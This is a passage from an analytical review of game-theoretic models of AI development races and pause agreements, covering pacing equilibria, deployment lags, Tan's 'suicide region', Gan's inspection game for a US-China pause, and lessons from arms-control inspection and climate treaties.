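Two firms that could have sustained pacing earlier may be unable to start it later. Suppose they are level with each other but have already passed the threshold. To return to safety they must pause, forgoing growth while still exposed to the danger of their existing models. At λ = 0.7, the formulas imply that this is worthwhile only if the firms are within about 0.035 of the threshold, which means a wait of up to about 0.07 time units. Beyond that, both do better by racing forever.

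At low hazards the result is also a little weaker than the table suggests. Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent racing is the only possible outcome if firms also discount the future steeply, which at λ = 0.3 means an *r* above 4.7. With *r* = 3, permanent pacing is impossible, but the theorem does not exclude more complicated patterns. In the middle range, firms patient enough that *r* + λ is below α can even earn more than they would from pacing if they cooperate unsafely, taking turns at development above the threshold.

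### The threat of permanent racing

A grim trigger can sustain pacing at hazards between the two cutoffs. Both firms pace until either departs, and then both race forever. If each firm sees the other's speed immediately, a breach at λ = 0.7 lowers a firm's payoff from 0.4 to 0.370, so neither has a reason to race first. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that will race forever. It is also the harshest credible threat, since no equilibrium gives either firm less than joint racing does.

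At λ = 1.2 the threat would not be credible, because a leader would rather slow down than carry it out. But the firms don't need the threat, because a lone racer gets only 0.370 even if its rival never reacts, which is less than the 0.4 from pacing.

The firms might agree to abandon the trigger's punishment, a weakness that subgame perfection does not test for because it requires only that neither firm would abandon the punishment alone. After a breach at λ = 0.7, both would still prefer to return to pacing, provided they have not gone far past the threshold. If they expect to agree to do so, the loss from a breach falls below 0.03 and the threat becomes a weaker deterrent. Carrying out the threat is also extremely dangerous, because under a constant hazard a race that never stops is certain to end in disaster. The model also leaves out the possibility that firms might misread each other's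 speed.

### Models that rivals cannot see

Labs can see what their rivals release but not everything those rivals have built. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag *L*, the time a new model stays internal before it becomes public, earns money and creates risk.

Suppose one firm secretly starts to race at λ = 0.7, and count time from the moment its faster models begin to come out. Its rival notices and starts to race as well, but the rival's own faster models need another *L* to reach the market. Until then the cheater's profits grow at α − β*g* = 1.5. Subtracting this from the discount rate of 3 and adding the hazard of 0.7 gives a net discount rate of 2.2. Afterwards profits grow at only α − β = 1, and the net rate is 2.7. The breach is therefore worth

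*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−2.2*L*))/2.2 + e^(−2.2*L*)/2.7

which simplifies to 0.4545 − 0.0842 × e^(−2.2*L*). Pacing survives as long as this is no more than 0.4. The two are equal when e^(−2.2*L*) = 0.648, which gives *L* = 0.197. At a lag of 0.1 the breach is worth 0.387 and the firms keep pacing, but at 0.3 it is worth 0.411 and they don't.

By the time both firms' faster models are on the market, the cheater has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, or about 0.1 at the critical lag. Punishment stops this lead from growing, but the cheater keeps it permanently because neither firm can exceed a speed of 1.

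The same calculation at other hazards shows how much secrecy pacing can withstand:

| Hazard λ | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

These lags are measured in the model's time units, not in months or years. A racing firm's own progress raises its profits by about 49 percent in 0.2 units, so whether a real delay counts as long depends on how quickly a technical lead turns into profit. The model probably understates the problem in one respect, because it treats AI models as harmless until they are released.

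A firm can therefore gain by giving up some of its own secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside experts from a body such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) who work inside a lab and track its internal progress. Early disclosure makes pacing possible over a wider range of hazards but does not guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Inspection that someone has to pay for needs a different model.

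### When a stop is final

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and models two firms that can each stop only once. The hazard in this model comes from advancing the frontier, so it disappears when both firms stop.

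If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, then in any equilibrium neither firm develops the technology past the point where the hazard outweighs the profit growth from its own progress. At that point, a firm would stop if its rival did. Each firm can predict this, so it knows that stopping will end the race.

When a rival takes longer to notice that a firm has stopped, it pulls ahead in the meantime and the danger continues. In the main example, racing forever is worth 1.18 and a joint stop is worth 10. Stopping first is still the better choice if the rival takes less than 15 time units on average to notice, even though a race at the example's hazard rate lasts only one time unit on average before disaster. With an average delay of 15 time units, the rival has just a 1 in 16 chance of noticing before disaster. A firm accepts those odds because a joint stop is worth more than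 eight times as much as the race. If detection is any slower, racing forever becomes an equilibrium alongside the joint stop.

Distrust can do more damage than slow news. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be of a kind that never stops, whatever happens. If detection takes 2 time units on average, the formulas divide the example into three ranges:

- If a firm gives less than about a 9 percent chance to its rival being willing to stop, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
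- Between about 9 and 17 percent, firms that are willing to stop may do so at once or may race forever.
- Above about 17 percent, such firms can still fail to stop, but the probability has an upper limit that shrinks as trust grows. At even odds the limit is about 4 percent.

The distrust has to be extreme to make disaster certain, but this again reflects the high value of a safe stop in the example.

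When trust is low, faster detection can prevent cooperation. At odds of 0.09, or about an 8 percent chance that the rival would stop, firms can still stop together if detection takes more than about 2.3 time units. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 time units, each firm prefers to keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Cooperation becomes possible again below about 0.56 time units, because detection is then fast enough for a firm to risk stopping first.

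### When a larger disaster does not deter

In these models, a more dangerous technology usually makes restraint easier. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first circulated in 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion about the size of the disaster. Two states compete to deploy AGI, and the first deployment ends the game. The AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, with probability π. It is then worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. If it is not aligned, both sides lose *D*. The leader also pays an investment cost *I*. The expected payoffs are

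Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state prefers to lead when the first line is larger than the second. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines and cancels, so *V* must be above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), whatever the size of *D*.

Suppose *I* = 10, π = 0.5 and the loser gets nothing. Each state then wants to deploy first once AGI is worth more than 20. If *D* is 100, deployment has a positive expected payoff only once AGI is worth more than 120. If *D* is 1,000, that threshold is 1,020, but each state still wants to deploy first above 20. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, and it widens as the disaster gets larger.

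Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds back from a first strike keeps the peace and avoids the destruction. *D* therefore enters only the attacker's payoff, and a more destructive war makes an attack less attractive. Holding back from deploying AGI does not protect a state in this way if its rival deploys.

The cancellation requires both states to expect the same π from either side. If a state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, its reason to lead grows by *D* times the difference. In the example with *D* = 100, believing that the rival's chance of success is 40 percent instead of 50 adds 10, which offsets the whole investment cost. The state would then want to deploy first at any positive value of AGI. In this case a larger disaster speeds up the race, and the states most worried about safety may race the hardest.

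### Why the models disagree

Tan's comparison leaves out the case in which neither side deploys. Tan openly treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". According to the University of Chicago's account, Dziuda's explanation of why firms stay in a race with a negative expected value also assumes that the others are racing anyway.

The result changes when the model includes the case where neither state deploys. Suppose AGI is worth 60 in the example with *D* = 100. The leader expects −30 and the follower −50, so a state that is sure its rival will deploy should try to deploy first. But if neither deploys, both get 0, which is better than −30. The suicide region is defined by a negative payoff to the leader, so everywhere inside it a state would rather wait if its rival waited too. The game is therefore a stag hunt again, and joint restraint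 is an equilibrium.

In this version, a larger disaster does deter deployment. If both states try to deploy and each has an even chance of being first, a state should hold back once it thinks its rival is more than 25 percent likely to hold back. With *D* = 1,000, a 2 percent chance is enough. The size of the disaster stops mattering only when a state is certain that its rival will deploy. Tan assumes that states are certain of this, while Fudenberg and Koh let each firm's behaviour depend on what it sees the other do.

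The models also differ in whether the race ends. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a lead raises profits but never ends the game, so a rival can always respond. In Tan's model, the first deployment leaves the loser with almost nothing and no later move, so deployment is the last round of a repeated game. Although Tan describes a continuous-time process, the thresholds come from a single comparison of payoffs at the moment of deployment.

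Tan also increases the size of the loss, whereas Fudenberg and Koh increase the chance that it happens. Even in Tan's formula, a higher chance of disaster deters states somewhat, because it makes the prize less certain. If π falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the value at which states rush to deploy rises from 20 to 100. This weakens Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals the danger, would not slow the race. The prediction holds if states learn only that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, but they could just as well learn that one is more likely.

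Fudenberg and Koh come closer to Tan's conclusion in an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, where firms face a permanent hazard, λ, after they stop, set by the highest capability reached. Firms then stop only when profit growth falls below λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which further progress adds to the hazard. With *r* = 0.1 and λ′ = 0.1, that limit is 0.5 at a hazard of 0.1 but only 0.1 at a hazard of 0.9. A firm whose profits grow at 0.3 would therefore stop at the lower hazard but continue at the higher one, because it would have little left to lose.

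The assumption that rivals can respond seems better for most of the period in which labs release successive models and watch each other's releases. Tan's model fits a final stretch in which one deployment could decide the race. Tan's discussion of verification supports this distinction. Reliable monitoring would calm the early race by showing that a rival is still far from deployment, but near the end it could show a laggard that it is about to lose and provoke a sprint.

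### Changing the payoffs

Tan concludes that voluntary pauses will fail unless the payoffs change, and calculates two ways to change them. A liability that falls only on the leader does not cancel out. If the loser gets nothing, a liability of 2*D* makes the leader wait until deployment is worthwhile for both states together. In the example with *D* = 100, this raises the threshold value for deployment from 20 to 220. Nobody could post collateral worth twice the damage of a global catastrophe, but a smaller liability would still help, since even 50 raises the threshold to 70.

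The leader would have to deposit the money in advance and would forfeit it by deploying without a safety certificate. This differs slightly from the formula, in which the leader pays only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned. The alternative is to share the prize, and in the same example the loser would need about 45 percent of it.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that such remedies need an authority to enforce them, and that no world government exists. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that earns its money from the labs. Labs could gain by sharing computing power, data and some research findings, but they rarely share them. With so few labs, partners are easy to find, but it is hard to work out which of their assets complement each other, and contracts are hard to write and verify. The broker arranges these deals and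 charges for them. Since the deals speed up AI development, it sets a Pigouvian fee, a charge equal to the harm an activity causes to others. It spends the money on alignment research, which raises π.

Labs will take part only if the fee is lower than both the gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. They must also keep using the matchmaker after it has introduced them. Kapelko uses repeated-game reasoning to argue that a lab that bypasses the matchmaker saves its half of the fee once but loses access to all future deals. If there is one deal per period, and each brings a lab 10 before it pays 4 as its half of the fee, the lab loses more from exclusion than it saves whenever the discount factor δ is above 0.4. This requires the matchmaker to notice the evasion and the other labs to respect the ban.

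Kapelko does not resolve a problem with the fee. It has to cover the added expected damage, so it grows in proportion to *D*, while the labs' gain from a deal does not. Suppose the value of AGI grows by 30 percent a year and an extra year of safety research raises π by 6 percentage points. By Kapelko's formula, the fee is smaller than the gain only if *D* is less than 2.5 times the combined value of the two labs' AGI projects. For a disaster that would ruin everyone, *D* should be far larger, so the labs would turn the deal down. That would avoid the extra speed, but the fund would stay empty.

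Closing the suicide region also requires very safe AI. If the loser keeps a 10 percent share, *I* = 10 and *D* = 100, the chance of misalignment has to fall to 1.25 percent. If the loser gets nothing, it has to fall to zero. The fund must reach its target before the leading lab reaches the value at which it would deploy. That value falls as AI becomes safer, because the prize becomes more certain. Kapelko therefore wants the scheme to start well before capabilities approach that value. Government programmes could ignore the scheme, and a sudden jump in capabilities could leave it too little time.

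The outcome also depends on which research the fund pays for. Some alignment work also makes models more capable, so part of the money speeds up the race. Kapelko derives a critical share for this leakage, above which no amount of money lets safety win. In a stricter version of the calculation, any leakage makes a very large fund counterproductive. Doubling the fund's income shortens the time to reach the safety target by a factor of about 1.4, but once leakage drives most capability growth, the same doubling roughly halves the time until the leading lab deploys. Kapelko would pay only for projects whose results correlate weakly with general capability, and expects that such projects will at first be scarcer than money.

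## Agreements as game trees: entry, monitoring, secret breach and response

In the dynamic models, a firm learns of its rival's breach without paying for the information. An agreement between rival states would need inspectors, and both states would have to fund and admit them. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models such an agreement as a game tree and asks how long it could last.

The players are the governments of two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, that are considering a pause in frontier development. Gan has in mind proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors counted chips and audited data centres. In his main example, the pause lasts 36 months, and the game covers the decisions at one review date during it.

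### From proposal to response

The game has five steps:

1. The leader proposes a monitoring intensity *m*, the monthly rate at which inspection would uncover a secret breach.
2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race.
3. If it accepts, each country pays η*m*, where η is the price of one unit of monitoring.
4. Each country then pauses or secretly advances, without seeing the other's choice.
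5. If only one advances, inspectors may discover it within the response window of *w* months. The other country then restarts its own programme or keeps waiting.

```
Leader proposes m
   Follower refuses  ->  open race                        1.0, 1.0
   Follower accepts  ->  each pays ηm, then chooses
      both pause                                          2.5, 2.5
      both advance                                        1.0, 1.0
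      one advances   ->  chance: found within w months
                            other country restarts        1.0, 1.0
                            other country waits           3.2, 0.6
                         chance: not found in time        3.2, 0.6
```

Where the payoffs differ, the cheater's comes first. The cost of monitoring still has to come off every payoff that follows acceptance.

Gan assumes that each country values survival at 1 and full control over advanced AI at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The assumed probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A joint pause is then worth *C* = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth *R* = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. An unanswered breach is worth *T* = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2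 to the cheater and leaves the other country with *S* = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Gan states that no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

Solving backwards starts with the country that has just learned of a breach. It gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is credible. A more dangerous race makes the agreement more valuable, but it can also undermine this threat. If a two-sided race carried a risk above about 53 percent and nothing else changed, restarting would be worth less than 0.6, and a cheater could count on its rival to stay paused.

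### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

If discoveries arrive at random at rate *m*, the probability that inspectors find nothing in *w* months is e^(−*mw*). A cheater gets *T* with that probability and *R* otherwise. It has already paid for the monitoring, so that cost does not affect its choice. It complies if

*C* ≥ e^(−*mw*)*T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*))*R*

Subtracting *R* from both sides and dividing by *T* − *R* gives e^(−*mw*) ≤ (*C* − *R*)/(*T* − *R*). Taking logarithms gives the deterrence condition:

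*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w*

In the example the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* has to be at least 0.0319 a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

That is slow, and a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of going undiscovered for the whole 12 months. The breach is unattractive only because a 32 percent chance of losing 1.5 offsets a 68 percent chance of gaining 0.7. A government that cheated because it valued control more than its rival assumed, or because it misjudged the odds, would probably go undiscovered. Cutting the chance of an undiscovered breach to 10 percent would take *m* = ln(10)/12, or about 0.19 a month, which is six times as much monitoring.

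The countries would refuse to pay for that much. Each agrees to enter only if *C* − η*m* is at least *R*, which gives the participation condition:

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/η

With η = 27, the limit is 1.5/27 = 0.0556 a month. Even at that limit, a breach at the start of the pause would succeed 51 percent of the time. Meeting the 10 percent standard would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, while cooperation would raise it by only 1.5. The gain would exceed the loss only if η fell below about 7.8.

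An agreement is possible when the deterrence minimum does not exceed the participation maximum. In the example, this requires a window of at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when both conditions hold. A country that expects the other to cheat gets 1.0 by cheating too. Pausing gets it 1.0 if inspectors find the breach in time and 0.6 otherwise. Inspection therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

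### Why the window shrinks

The follower's window is the time it would need to overtake the paused leader, minus any time the leader needs to restart. Gan sets the overtaking time at 12 months at the start of the pause, although the follower is only six months behind. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, meaning that it learns from the leader's work. Overtaking takes longer than six months because diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer, and the follower then depends on its own, slower research.

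During the pause, capabilities stay fixed while installed compute keeps doubling, as in Gan's model of racing labs. A programme that starts later has the same starting capabilities but more chips, so it catches up sooner. The gap that both governments can see stays the same, but there is less time to respond to a breach.

| Month of the pause | Window (months) | Slowest average discovery time that deters (months) | Cost of that monitoring to each country | Less than the 1.5 gain from cooperation? |
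|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 1.80 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that at least one condition fails. Inspectors could still deter a breach at month 24, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. A treaty that promised detection within a year would fail earlier, since by month 12 a cheater needs only 8.61 months to overtake.

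Month 18.9 is well short of Plan A's five years, but the date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a cheater to overtake the leader before the leader's scheduled restart. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The date falls to month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart its programme or compute doubles every three months instead of six. A treaty that also froze chip stocks would stop the window from shrinking in this model, but both countries would also have to give up commercial uses of new chips.

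The countries can also make compliance more attractive. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the risk falls by about a third if the follower matches the leader's safety research during the pause. Applying that cut to the 10 percent risk in the game raises *C* to 2.6 and extends the agreement to month 25.5. A larger gain from cooperation makes cheating less tempting and lets each country pay for more inspections.

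The game assumes much lower catastrophe risks than the takeoff scenario from which it takes its catch-up times. When Gan uses the scenario's own figures, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk, so the threat to restart is not credible until after 6.1 months of safety research. The agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. In a version where racing carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible immediately, but cooperation is worth less and the agreement fails at month 0.1. The shrinking window appears in every version, but the model gives little basis for predicting how long a real agreement would last.

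The game also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first month and meets no response does overtake the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it before either side reaches that milestone.

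### Why equals find agreement harder

Unlike a follower that depends on diffusion, a follower with as much compute as the leader does not slow down as it approaches the leader. If it starts six months behind and relies only on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The countries could never reach an agreement at the baseline price, but halving the price reduces the critical window to 3.45 months, and they could then start one.

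If two countries are equally capable, a cheater is ahead at once, so the window defined above is zero. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would decide the contest. If the lead must equal the first 12 months of full-speed progress, an agreement between equals can last until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, no agreement is possible.

Unequal stakes can also undermine an agreement. If the leader expects 55 percent of the control after a race, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, and the agreement ends at month 10.8. An agreement is therefore easiest to sustain when the follower is well behind in research but can still expect a good share of the outcome, though few followers are likely to be in that position.

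### What inspection games add

The deterrence condition predates work on AI agreements. The US arms control agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection in the early 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the resulting models, in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking.

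In the basic version in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), a state gets 0 if it complies, gains *d* from an undetected violation, and loses *b* from a detected one. It complies if the probability of escaping detection is below *b*/(*b* + *d*). In Gan's example, an undetected breach gains 0.7 over compliance and a detected one loses 1.5, so the threshold is 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. Gan adds to this by connecting the probability of escaping detection to a window that shrinks as compute grows, and to a price that both sides have to accept.

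Gan also assumes that every finding is true. Avenhaus shows that when false alarms are possible, full compliance is not an equilibrium if the inspector decides whether to inspect at the same time as the state decides whether to comply. If the state were certain to comply, inspections could only cause false alarms, so the inspector would stop inspecting, and the state would then have a reason to cheat.

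The inspector can solve this by credibly announcing its strategy first, which can deter the state every time. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter by Avenhaus and Canty (1996), analyses games of this kind. Gan's tree has the same order, since both countries fix and fund the monitoring before they choose whether to comply. The tree assumes that the inspections then take place, even after years in which they have found nothing.

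The penalty needed to deter a violation also depends on the timing of visits. Avenhaus considers a facility that is inspected thoroughly at the end of each year, where the state gains more the longer a violation runs. Without earlier visits, the penalty has to exceed the gain from a full year's violation. Ignoring false alarms, his formulas imply that one additional visit halves the required penalty if it never misses a violation. If the state cannot tell when that visit happens, the required penalty falls to about 37 percent of the year's gain, because the state cannot wait for the inspectors to leave before starting a violation.

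A fixed quota of visits has a related weakness. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) finds that a state acts legally as long as inspections remain, if the inspector has committed to a randomised schedule. Once the state knows that the inspectors have used up their visits, inspections no longer deter it. The constant discovery rate in Gan's game avoids this problem, and a treaty could approximate it by not fixing the number of visits.

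### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

In Gan's model, countries punish a breach themselves because nobody else will. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) treats this lack of third-party enforcement as the essential feature of environmental treaties. Such a treaty holds only if each country prefers joining to staying out, and complying to cheating, given how the others would respond.

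*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) adds the requirement that the punishing countries, as a group, prefer to carry out the punishment, because otherwise they would agree to overlook the breach. The grim trigger failed this requirement, which also limits how many countries can cooperate.

Suppose a country that paces loses 5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 2. No country would pace alone. If three countries pace, each gets 6 − 5 = 1. If one of them quits, the other two would get 4 − 5 = −1 by continuing, so they stop too and the quitter loses its gain, which makes the agreement self-enforcing. With four countries, each gets 8 − 5 = 3 if all pace. But if one quits, the other three still get 6 − 5 = 1 each by continuing, so they would rather carry on than punish it. The quitter then gets 6 instead of 3, so full cooperation fails even though there is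 more to gain from it.

Barrett finds that, in general, the more there is to gain in total, the fewer countries can sustain full cooperation, and that an agreement among all 200 or so countries is self-enforcing only when the gains are small. The small number of frontier AI powers is therefore an advantage, but a two-country agreement may lose that advantage if a third country becomes capable enough to matter.

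Gan's agreement passes the test only because Gan assumes that a country that has started to advance cannot stop before the game ends. Once cheating is discovered, both countries would get 2.5 by returning to the pause and only 1.0 by racing. If they could return, the cheater would lose nothing by being caught, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. In practice, a caught government might well offer to stop, so an agreement may need a penalty that applies even if it does, such as a loss of chips or a period of stricter inspection.

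Barrett and Gan also differ on whether participation or compliance is harder to secure. In Barrett's model, a threat strong enough to keep countries from withdrawing also keeps them from cheating, because the worst a cheater can do is behave like an outsider. Compliance therefore needs no extra enforcement, provided the other countries notice the cheating. In Gan's game, compliance is harder to secure because a secret cheater gets a head start, while a country that refuses to join sets off a race immediately.

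Participation can still fail if outsiders benefit from the members' restraint. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals addresses this by restricting trade between members and non-members. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argues that a treaty has to secure participation, compliance and substantial action together, since negotiators can always get two of them by giving up the third. After the United States left the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, negotiators kept Canada and Japan in it by relaxing their obligations. An AI treaty could likewise attract every major developer by setting a limit that none of them expected to reach.

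### When inspectors learn too much

The price η covers only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the budget for inspectors negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. They argue that the problem with monitoring is that inspectors learn things they were not sent to find.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and another monitors it. The monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, which they call the transparency requirement. It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information, by attacking or arming itself, than keep the deal, which they call the security requirement. No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe. They show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

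Coe and Vaynman prove that, without the security problem, some level of monitoring always supports a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. Gan's participation condition shows how much that result depends on cheap inspections. In his example, monitoring at the start of the pause already uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains. If inspections are as cheap as Coe and Vaynman believe, his agreement would last much longer, and secrecy would be the main obstacle.

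Inspections could stop the agreement from starting at all if they revealed too much about each country's methods. Suppose each country learned enough from them to raise the value of an unanswered breach from 3.2 to 4.0. The logarithm in the deterrence condition would rise from 0.383 to 0.693, and the critical window would rise from 6.89 to about 12.5 months, which is longer than the window on the first day.

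Coe and Vaynman support their theory with cases that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this obstruction to Saddam Hussein's belief that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through espionage, but could not agree to limit air and ground forces, which would have required inspectors. Several other explanations, such as domestic politics, also fit each case, but the same difficulty with inspections appears in very different settings.

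By their criteria, AI is a mixed case. A limit is easier to verify safely when it concerns a few large facilities that hold no other secrets. The largest training clusters are few and hard to hide, but they also hold trained models and research methods, and some may do military work. Counting chips would expose less than reading training records, but inspectors would also learn less about what the chips are doing.

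### If the players are companies

Companies, unlike states, are usually subject to courts. Barrett notes that firms can write a contract and leave enforcement to the courts when their cooperation is legal. If it is illegal, they may not even be able to negotiate openly, which is the antitrust worry Felstead raised. A government can also make the rules compulsory, which removes the branch of the game tree in which a player refuses to join, at least for companies that cannot move their training abroad.

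A court can add a fine to the loss from being caught. If a cheater in Gan's game had to pay a fine of 2 as well as fall back to the race, the logarithm would be ln(4.2/3.5) = 0.182, and the critical window would fall from 6.89 to about 3.3 months. This is a slightly larger reduction than halving the price of monitoring would produce.

Fines also allow more time to detect a breach. A government gains nothing from discovering a rival's breach too late, but a court can fine a company years afterwards if the company is still solvent and still answers to the court. If the breach led to a catastrophe or a decisive lead, there might be no one able to collect the fine.

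If companies are free to stay out of an agreement, the fine for cheating can be too large as well as too small, because inspectors sometimes punish compliant members. Suppose that membership brings a company 2 after the costs of compliance, perhaps through licences or access to shared safety research, and that cheating brings it 6 more than complying. Inspectors have a 50 percent chance of fining a cheater and a 5 percent chance of fining a compliant member. A fine *F* deters cheating if (0.50 − 0.05)*F* is more than 6, so *F* must exceed 13.3. A compliant company will join only if its expected wrongful fine, 0.05*F*, is less than 2, so *F* must stay below 40.

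| Chance of penalty if cheating | Chance of penalty if complying | Fine needed to deter | Largest fine companies accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 13.3 | 40 |
| 30% | 5% | 24 | 40 |
| 20% | 5% | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 15% | 17.1 | 13.3 |

The two limits are equal in the third row, and no fine works in the last. A higher fine cannot make up for unreliable inspections. Better detection lowers the fine needed without discouraging anyone from joining, and fewer false findings help with both limits.

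Membership is probably worth more when more of the industry belongs. Suppose compliance costs 2, and membership is worth 5 if every frontier developer is a verified member and proportionally less otherwise. The net benefit of 2 used above then corresponds to 80 percent coverage. With a fine of 20, a compliant company expects to lose 1 to false findings, so joining is worthwhile only if members hold more than 60 percent of frontier capacity. A scheme that starts with half the industry would lose its members, while one starting with three quarters could grow to include everyone. The largest developers may therefore have to join at the same time.

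### Pledges that depend on other pledges

Without waiting for a regulator, a lab can promise to slow down if its rivals do. Hassabis's remark at Davos had this form. A lab that makes this promise never has to hold back alone, but conditional promises can fail to determine what the labs should do. If two labs each promise to match the other, they keep their promises whether both slow down or both race. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, they can't both keep their promises.

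*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids the circularity by making each player's commitment depend on the other's commitment rather than on the other's action. In its example, a divorcing couple faces a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. The lawyers recognise each other's type, so the outcome is always well defined.

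Two labs could try the same with a pledge that reads: pace if the other lab has signed this pledge, and race otherwise. Using the payoffs from the first prisoner's dilemma, and allowing each lab to stay uncommitted and simply race or pace, the game becomes:

| | B signs | B races | B paces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **A races** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **A paces** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

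Signing never leaves A worse off than racing or pacing without a pledge, and it leaves A better off if B signs. Joint signing is an equilibrium, so the labs can cooperate in a game they play only once, without relying on each other's goodwill or the threat of punishment in later rounds.

The general theorem covers every two-player game with finitely many actions. For each game, Kalai and colleagues construct a single set of voluntary commitments that supports, in equilibrium, any pair of average payoffs the players could reach by choosing outcomes jointly, including by lottery. The only condition is that each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. For the two labs, the possible payoffs include 3 each, but also 3.5 for one lab and 1.5 for the other, and the 1 each from joint racing. The theorem therefore shows that good agreements can exist, but not that labs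 would choose one. Kalai and colleagues expect players would need to talk beforehand to settle on the same contract.

A pledge has to specify an action for every pledge the other side might make, so "we will be more careful than our competitors" fails if two labs adopt it. Each side must also be able to see the other's pledge and know the other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* relaxes the payoff requirement by letting players reveal private information only if the other side does too, which might suit labs that do not want to disclose their capabilities first.

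Binding the signatory is harder. In the theorem, the commitment itself carries out the action, as a lawyer or computer program might, but a lab that signs a pledge still controls its own training runs and would gain 1 by racing in secret. The pledge solves the problem of who goes first, but enforcing it requires the same inspections and penalties as any other agreement.

Experience with conditional offers in climate policy is discouraging. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax on condition that other rich countries adopted one, and dropped it when they refused. Before Kyoto, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15 percent if the others did the same, and settled for 8. In 2007 the European Union promised a 20 percent cut by 2020, or 30 percent if other industrialised countries matched it. Barrett, writing a year later, doubted that the offer would change what those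 countries did. Such an offer gives a rival a reason to act only if the rival gains more from the extra restraint than it loses by matching it. The 2007 offer made only 10 percentage points conditional, since Europe had promised the first 20 whatever the others did.

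## Simulated populations of developers under pledges, fines and rewards

Evolutionary game theory assumes much less foresight than the models discussed so far. Each developer in a large population follows a simple strategy. From time to time, one developer compares its payoff with another's and, if the other earns more, is likely to copy its strategy. Successful strategies therefore spread without any developer having to work out an equilibrium. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts proposed this approach in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, partly because Armstrong's race model leaves out how teams adapt over time.

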